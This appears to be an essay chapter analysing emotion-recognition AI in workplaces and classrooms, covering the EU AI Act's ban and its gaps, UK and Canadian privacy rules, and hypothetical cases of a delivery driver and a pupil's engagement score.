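There is little evidence that using emotion sensing only for wellbeing would help. Mantello and Ho cite a study of about 33,000 people at 160 worksites, which found no discernible difference in absence or performance between sites with wellness programmes and those without. Those were general programmes, so the finding is only indirect evidence against emotion sensing. More fundamentally, measuring stress does not reduce an excessive workload. Thomas and Docherty (2025), in *Empathy code*, urge organisations to tackle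 the causes of negative emotions at work, and warn that automating empathy could alienate staff and erode trust.

Who controls the data matters more than the stated purpose. If an employee uses a stress tracker that keeps the data on her own device, and she can stop using it without anyone at work knowing, most of the argument about power doesn't apply. It does apply once her employer can see her scores, even if the employer means well.

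### What the EU has banned

In 2021, EU data protection authorities called for a ban on all emotional AI except for health or research purposes. The Commission's draft AI Act that year did not ban inferring emotions at work. The final Act does, but its ban covers only workplaces and education, which is much narrower than the authorities wanted.

Article 5(1)(f), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in those two settings, unless they are for medical or safety reasons. It covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it, so it binds both vendors and employers. Marassi explains how the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret it:

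- **Workplace** includes online work and every stage from recruitment to dismissal. The ban does not protect customers, so a call centre may analyse a caller's voice if it has safeguards against picking up the agent's emotions.
- **Emotion** has a broad meaning. It leaves out fatigue, but the guidelines appear to treat stress as an emotion.
- **Medical reasons** do not include general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression. Many workplace wellbeing products therefore fall under the ban.
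- **Safety reasons** might cover monitoring stress or attention in dangerous jobs, such as construction. The employer must still consider whether something less invasive would work.

The rule also distinguishes expressions from feelings. According to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), software may report that a job candidate is smiling but may not infer that the candidate is happy. A vendor could exploit this by relabelling "happy" as "smiling" and leaving the manager to draw the conclusion.

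The guidelines come close to Tom's "no detriment" condition in one place. They allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect appraisal or promotion, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports.

Horiuchi (2026) explains in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the July 2026 amendments to the Act kept the ban but postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A stress monitor that qualifies for the safety exception can therefore operate until then without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection law still applies. No fine or court ruling under the workplace ban appears to be public. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, another trade article, criticizes vendors for still selling voice-based mood detection for staff.

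### The gap for text, and "unintentional empathy"

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about the body such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not repeat that limit. Horiuchi explains that the Commission's guidelines still interpret the ban as limited to biometric data, so it does not cover the analysis of written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

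For now, developers can rely on the narrower reading of the ban. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), a technical paper on predicting a speaker's next emotion, notes that the ban does not categorically cover text-only inference, which most of the paper's experiments use. The paper still recommends telling people when a system is monitoring them and having a human review important predictions.

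An employer may not infer from an agent's voice that she is frustrated, but on the Commission's reading it may infer this from her chat messages, even though the consequences for her could be identical. Other rules still apply to the text tool, including data protection law and, from December 2027, the high-risk duties for AI that monitors employees' performance. Horiuchi proposes closing the gap by attaching duties to any technological claim about an identifiable person's mental state, whatever data it comes from. Using such a claim in a major employment decision would require validation for that purpose, independent review and a way to contest the result.

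In *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025), McStay and Bakir identify a different gap. They argue that the Act's definition reflects criticism of systems that reduce people to emotion labels read from their bodies. Some newer systems respond to feelings without labelling them, and this empathy can be "unintentional", a side effect of how the systems work. For example, a workplace chatbot might soften its replies to a curt employee without recording that she is angry.

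They propose complementing legislation with international soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as ethical standards. Soft law could give developers and research ethics committees detailed guidance and anticipate problems before legislators address them. The Emotional AI Lab now lists one such standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, which covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI "partners" and came from a working group that McStay chaired.

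Soft law suits this problem better than it suits AffecTECH. A developer who has not noticed that a chatbot adapts to users' moods may welcome guidance, but an employer that wants to know which employees are resentful has a reason to ignore that guidance, and its employees cannot make it comply.

### A delivery driver's camera

Imagine an EU delivery company that puts a camera in each cab. One afternoon it flags a driver as tired, and an hour later as angry. The ban treats the two alerts differently, and the position changes again with the source of the data and what the company does with the result:

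| Inference | Use | Position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, from the driver's eyes | Alert in the cab | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Anger, from the driver's face | Alert in the cab | Prohibited unless the safety exception applies |
| Anger, from the driver's face | Appraisal by a manager | Prohibited |
| Anger, from messages typed to the depot | Appraisal by a manager | Outside the ban, on the Commission's reading |

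The in-cab anger alert is the hard case. Marassi thinks the safety exception could cover systems that detect transport workers' emotional states to prevent accidents. But the company would have to show that detecting anger is proportionate, and it would lack the official crash estimates that exist for fatigue and distraction. It would also have to explain why a less invasive measure, such as a more realistic delivery schedule, would not be enough. Its argument would be weaker still if the alerts went to a manager as well as the driver.

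The fatigue alert is lawful under this article, but the company could still misuse it. A manager who receives a log of when a driver was tired could use it to cut the driver's hours, and only data protection and employment law would limit this.

### The UK position

The EU ban does not apply to employers' use of these systems in the UK, where the workshops took place. Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned companies against emotional analysis in October 2022. The warning did not ban the practice, so a British call centre could still try to justify a system like AffecTECH under general data protection law.

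An employer that wanted to score its agents' voices would need a lawful basis and probably a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The regulator's examples of high-risk processing include large-scale profiling of staff, monitoring of remote workers and health monitoring through wearables. Urquhart and colleagues expect emotion sensing to count as high-risk too. An assessment can force the employer to explain why it wants the scores, but it does not give the agents a veto.

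## Education: measuring pupils' feelings and attention

Pupils have less say over monitoring than employees do, because they have to attend school and adults choose the software. Some of that software scores how attentive or engaged each pupil seems. Some also tries to quantify "social and emotional learning", the part of schooling concerned with managing feelings, persevering and working with others. McStay's *Emotional AI and EdTech* (2019) concentrates on products that use facial coding, while his *Automated empathy in education* (2022) also covers systems that track posture, voice and computer use.

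### From tutoring software to classroom scores

Emotion sensing in education began in research labs. Around 2001, Rosalind Picard, who coined the term "affective computing", worked on a computerised "learning companion" that would observe a child through a camera and respond to the child's mood. By 2012, Sidney D'Mello's Affective AutoTutor monitored students' faces, movements and patterns of use for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. It responded with encouragement, using a suitable facial expression and tone of voice.

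Those tutors used the inference to decide how to respond to the student, whereas the commercial products McStay describes are meant more to give teachers a measurement. Intel's education branch has researched a system that tracks the pupil's face, head and upper body with a camera, logs keyboard and mouse use, and times each task. The system had not reached UK classrooms in 2022. Intel also worked with Classroom Technologies on Class, which runs on top of Zoom and supposedly detects boredom, distraction or confusion by comparing students' expressions with the material they are studying.

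Hanwang Education's Class Care System reached trials in China. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 reported in 2021 that neither students nor teachers there liked emotion-sensing systems, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because the feedback gave teachers nothing to act on.

Microsoft's Azure Face service offered eight emotion labels, including happiness and contempt. In 2022 the company announced that it would retire them in 2023. McStay points out that Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" its other systems, though many people took the announcement as a retreat from emotion recognition altogether. Google's image-analysis service still offered emotion detection from faces when he wrote.

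### One pupil's engagement score

In a hypothetical 40-minute maths lesson, a camera checks a girl's gaze every ten seconds, and software counts each look away from the screen as disengagement. She is looking away in 72 of the 240 checks, so the software gives her 70%. In 48 of those 72 checks she is staring at the ceiling while she works out an answer, and in the other 24 her mind has wandered, so she is working for 90% of the lesson. The boy beside her scores 95% because he keeps his eyes on the screen, although he is thinking about football.

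The scores then go to the teacher's dashboard. The teacher will ignore the girl's score if they saw her look up and then write down the right answer, but with 30 pupils in the class, they may well have missed this and tell her to concentrate.

At the end of term the school adds her average engagement score to her record. Averaging over many lessons does not correct the error, because she looks at the ceiling whenever she thinks. Next year's teacher sees "70% engaged" but doesn't see that she was thinking or that her answers were right, and may put her in a lower group. She can also learn to raise her score by staring at the screen, whether or not she is learning more. ARTICLE 19 found that students in the Chinese trials feigned interest to earn rewards.

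### What accurate software would fix

*Emotional AI and EdTech* raises two separate kinds of concern. The methodological concern is that the software labels pupils unreliably and that a pupil could suffer if a school acts on a wrong label. The 2022 essay adds reasons to think that errors would be common and would affect some groups more than others. McStay cites Barrett and colleagues' finding that facial coding is especially poor with children, who are still learning to express emotion. He also cites a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, in which systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ were disproportionately likely to label Black people's faces as negative, particularly as angry, when an expression was ambiguous.

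The premise that schools act on the labels has less support. McStay writes of the "scope for" material effects but does not document a pupil who lost a place or a grade. The risk depends heavily on what a school does with the score. If the girl's 70% is deleted when the lesson ends, the worst result is probably an unfair telling-off.

McStay's ethical and legal concern starts from children's rights, including privacy and freedom of thought. Emotion sensing intrudes on both, and the companies that sell it want the data for their own purposes. Education is supposed to serve children and the public, so a school should not let a supplier profit from pupils' feelings in ways that harm the pupils.

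If the software could tell thinking from daydreaming, the girl would get her 90%, and most of the argument about method would no longer apply. But the software would also catch the boy, and it would catch the girl during the 24 checks when her mind wandered. McStay thinks that people need some "mental and emotional reserve" to flourish, and an accurate system would leave pupils less of it. Greater accuracy would also require more data, as he had warned of emotional AI in general. In a classroom, that would include who else is in the room and who is teaching. Prégent concludes that accuracy may sometimes be a reason for regulators to hold back a system.

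Teachers read faces all day, and nobody calls it a violation of freedom of thought. A good teacher notices a boy's glazed look and asks him a question. A camera that checks every pupil 240 times a lesson and keeps the results is different, because the teacher looks only occasionally, the boy can see her looking, and she has probably forgotten it by the next day. The comparison with teachers does have force against McStay's broader conclusion, though, since a device that only prompted the teacher to visit a table, and stored nothing, would be much closer to what teachers already do.

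McStay's commercial objection would also apply to a perfectly accurate system, but a school could address part of it by contract. He worries that companies use inferences about pupils to train their models and then sell the improved models elsewhere, for instance to test reactions to advertisements. A ban on reuse would address that if the school could check compliance. Connected by Data's *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (2024) describes UK participants who wanted a minimum share of the profits from AI in education to go back to schools. Many wanted the money to pay for AI tools in schools that could not afford them. They were considering educational AI in general, not emotion sensing, and sharing the profits would not restore pupils' privacy.

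### Frustrated with what?

Nathalie DiBerardino and Luke Stark make a conceptual criticism in *(Anti)-Intentional Harms* (2023), a conference paper that accompanies DiBerardino's interview in *Emotion AI in education*, an Education Technology Society podcast episode. The title plays on "intentionality", the philosophical term for the way a mental state is about something. A pupil may be frustrated with a question, with a classmate, or because she has missed breakfast. Theories that treat an emotion as a bodily reaction with a distinct facial expression leave out what the emotion is about, and so does a dashboard that shows "frustrated, 80%".

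This criticism applies even where McStay's argument about method does not, because the label could be correct every time and still omit what the teacher needs to know. A pupil struggling with a hard question needs a different response from one who missed breakfast. McStay makes a similar practical point when he asks whether inattention during a lesson means that the content or the delivery was boring. The systems do not show which was the problem or how to improve either.

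Class compares the pupil's expression with the material on the screen, and a developer could reply that it was designed to supply the missing part in this way. The comparison helps a little, because it identifies what the pupil was looking at, which is often what she was thinking about. But as the example of the boy and his football shows, a pupil can easily look at one thing while thinking about another.

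### Pupils who do not ask for help

The best argument for these tools is that, by monitoring every child closely, they could identify struggling pupils whom a teacher in a crowded class might not notice for weeks. Some of these pupils never raise a hand, and others are new to the language or have a disability that makes it hard to ask for help. McStay acknowledges that promise. He also says that educational technology in general could improve lives where schools are distant, overcrowded or short of good teachers, or where there is conflict. A child without an adequate teacher may have no alternative to an imperfect automated tutor.

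However, facial coding may be least accurate for these pupils. Umwelt's *emotion recognition ai and autism*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, describes systems that are trained on the faces of people who are not autistic and systematically misread those who are. This is at least plausible, since a child whose face gives a teacher few of the expected cues also gives few to a camera that looks for the same ones.

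Teachers could identify many of these pupils through less intrusive signals. A child who has spent ten minutes on a two-minute question probably needs help, whatever her expression, and a private "I'm stuck" button would let her ask for it. Neither signal works for every pupil. A child who cannot use the button might benefit from a tool trained to recognise her own signs of distress, if her family and teachers choose it with her and can check its estimates against what they know. Her needs are a good reason for individual support, but they do not justify monitoring the rest of the class by camera.

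### General Comment 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child published General Comment 25 in 2021 to explain how states should apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child to the digital environment. The Emotional AI Lab submitted evidence on emotion data in education and toys, and McStay believes the committee listened. The text refers to emotion analytics in paragraphs 42, 62 and 68, and treats it as an interference with children's privacy and their freedom of thought and belief. Paragraph 62 adds that automated systems should not be used to influence children's emotions or behaviour, or to limit their opportunities. A school that used the girl's 70% to move her down a group could be limiting her opportunities in this way.

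A vendor could quote other paragraphs in its favour, such as paragraph 99, which welcomes technology that strengthens engagement between teachers and students. That sounds like an engagement dashboard, but McStay rejects this reading because of the problems with method and discrimination. He also relies on paragraph 101, which requires digital technology to have an educational justification and not to undermine in-person teaching.

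Paragraph 103 calls for standards to stop companies from misusing or commercially exploiting children's personal data. McStay sees a gap in the word "personal", because a vendor can report only that a class was 82% attentive and say that it holds no data about any individual. His argument about group privacy applies here too, and he adds that pupils who know a camera is scoring the class may censor themselves even if it never singles anyone out. The self-censorship argument seems stronger because it does not need a theory of group rights. A class score can also affect the teacher, whose manager may compare it with other classes' scores.

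### Limits for schools

In 2019 McStay proposed a list of considerations for any classroom that adopted these technologies, which left the door open. By 2022 he had concluded that they were incompatible with present and near-future social values, even with better methods. The problems that he lists still suggest tests for a school that disagrees with him:

- Can the school teach successfully without the data? If so, it should not collect them.
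- Does the supplier earn more when pupils do better, or only when it gathers more faces?
- Will anyone use the inferences to train products for other markets?
- Could the scores later feed into decisions that have nothing to do with the lesson?

McStay objects to sensing children's bodies, but not to all technology that involves feeling. He sees value in virtual reality that lets pupils explore a distant place or a historical event, as long as it does not profile their faces or behaviour.

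### Public attitudes

The lab's 2022 survey of UK adults included schools among its ten uses of emotional AI. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports that majorities were uncomfortable with most of the ten, but it does not give the figures for schools, which are in the archived dataset. The nearest published answers are about "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's tone of voice. Asked whether such a toy sounded fun, 38% were comfortable, 34% were not and 28% did not know. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise.

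Those answers fit McStay's view that commercial use of the data is a large part of the problem. In one of the workshops for older people, Ron described how a toy might detect that a child is struggling with reading, and the company might then offer the parents a product to fix it. Companies could sell to schools in the same way. But parents can decline to buy a toy, and the survey's figures don't show whether people would trust a school to protect the data better than a toymaker.

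### What the EU ban leaves open

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classed emotion recognition in education as high-risk. The final Act bans it, with the same exceptions as in the workplace, so an EU school can no longer use a camera to label pupils as bored or frustrated.

Attention is a less clear case because the ban refers to emotions. Under the Commission's guidelines, schools may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention, but they may use exam software that only tracks where a student is looking. The girl's camera records only her gaze. If it reported "looked away 72 times", the school could reasonably argue that the ban did not apply. That argument is much weaker once the dashboard labels her "disengaged", although a teacher could easily draw the same conclusion from the count.

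A developer might adapt to the ban by relying on non-biometric data. Of Intel's three inputs, the camera images are biometric, but the time a pupil takes over a task is not. On the Commission's reading, the ban would not cover a tutoring system that inferred frustration from slow progress and the wording of typed answers. Nor would it cover an emotion-sensing language app that a family chose to use at home, unless a school required it.

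Outside the EU, more general rules apply to schools. McStay noted in 2022 that the UK had no specific regulation on emotion profiling and children. In 2021, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had suggested that eye tracking and facial expressions could help people understand engagement and design better teaching materials.

### Canada's Children's Privacy Code

Canada's privacy commissioner helped to fund *The Machine-Readable Child* (2025), for which Rosner and McStay interviewed experts, regulators and child advocates about emotional AI in education, toys, games and AI companions. They concluded that children are especially vulnerable because their emotional skills are still developing, they are easier to manipulate, and they often do not know that anyone is collecting data. PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, has no specific protection for children's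 data, biometric data or emotion data, and they judged it poorly suited to deterring the harms. They proposed changes to the law and supplied a module for privacy impact assessments.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its *Children's privacy code* on 20 October 2026, and the Emotional AI Lab welcomed the news, noting that the code addresses emotional analytics. Under the code, companies should not use children's personal information to build profiles of them. A record of one pupil's engagement scores over a term looks very much like such a profile. Companies should also ask for opt-in consent to any use of the information that is not essential. Where profiling informs an automated decision about a child, the child's best interests should come first.

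Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), written by a privacy lawyer, explains that the Code is the commissioner's interpretation of PIPEDA and creates no new legal duties. The Code also concerns businesses, so it applies more directly to a company that sells classroom software than to a public school that buys it. Young people would generally give their own consent from the age of 13, but that consent means little if they can refuse the camera only by leaving the lesson.

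Parliament could go further by passing Bill C-36. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that the bill would replace PIPEDA, treat children's data as sensitive and create a regulator that could impose fines of C$25 million.
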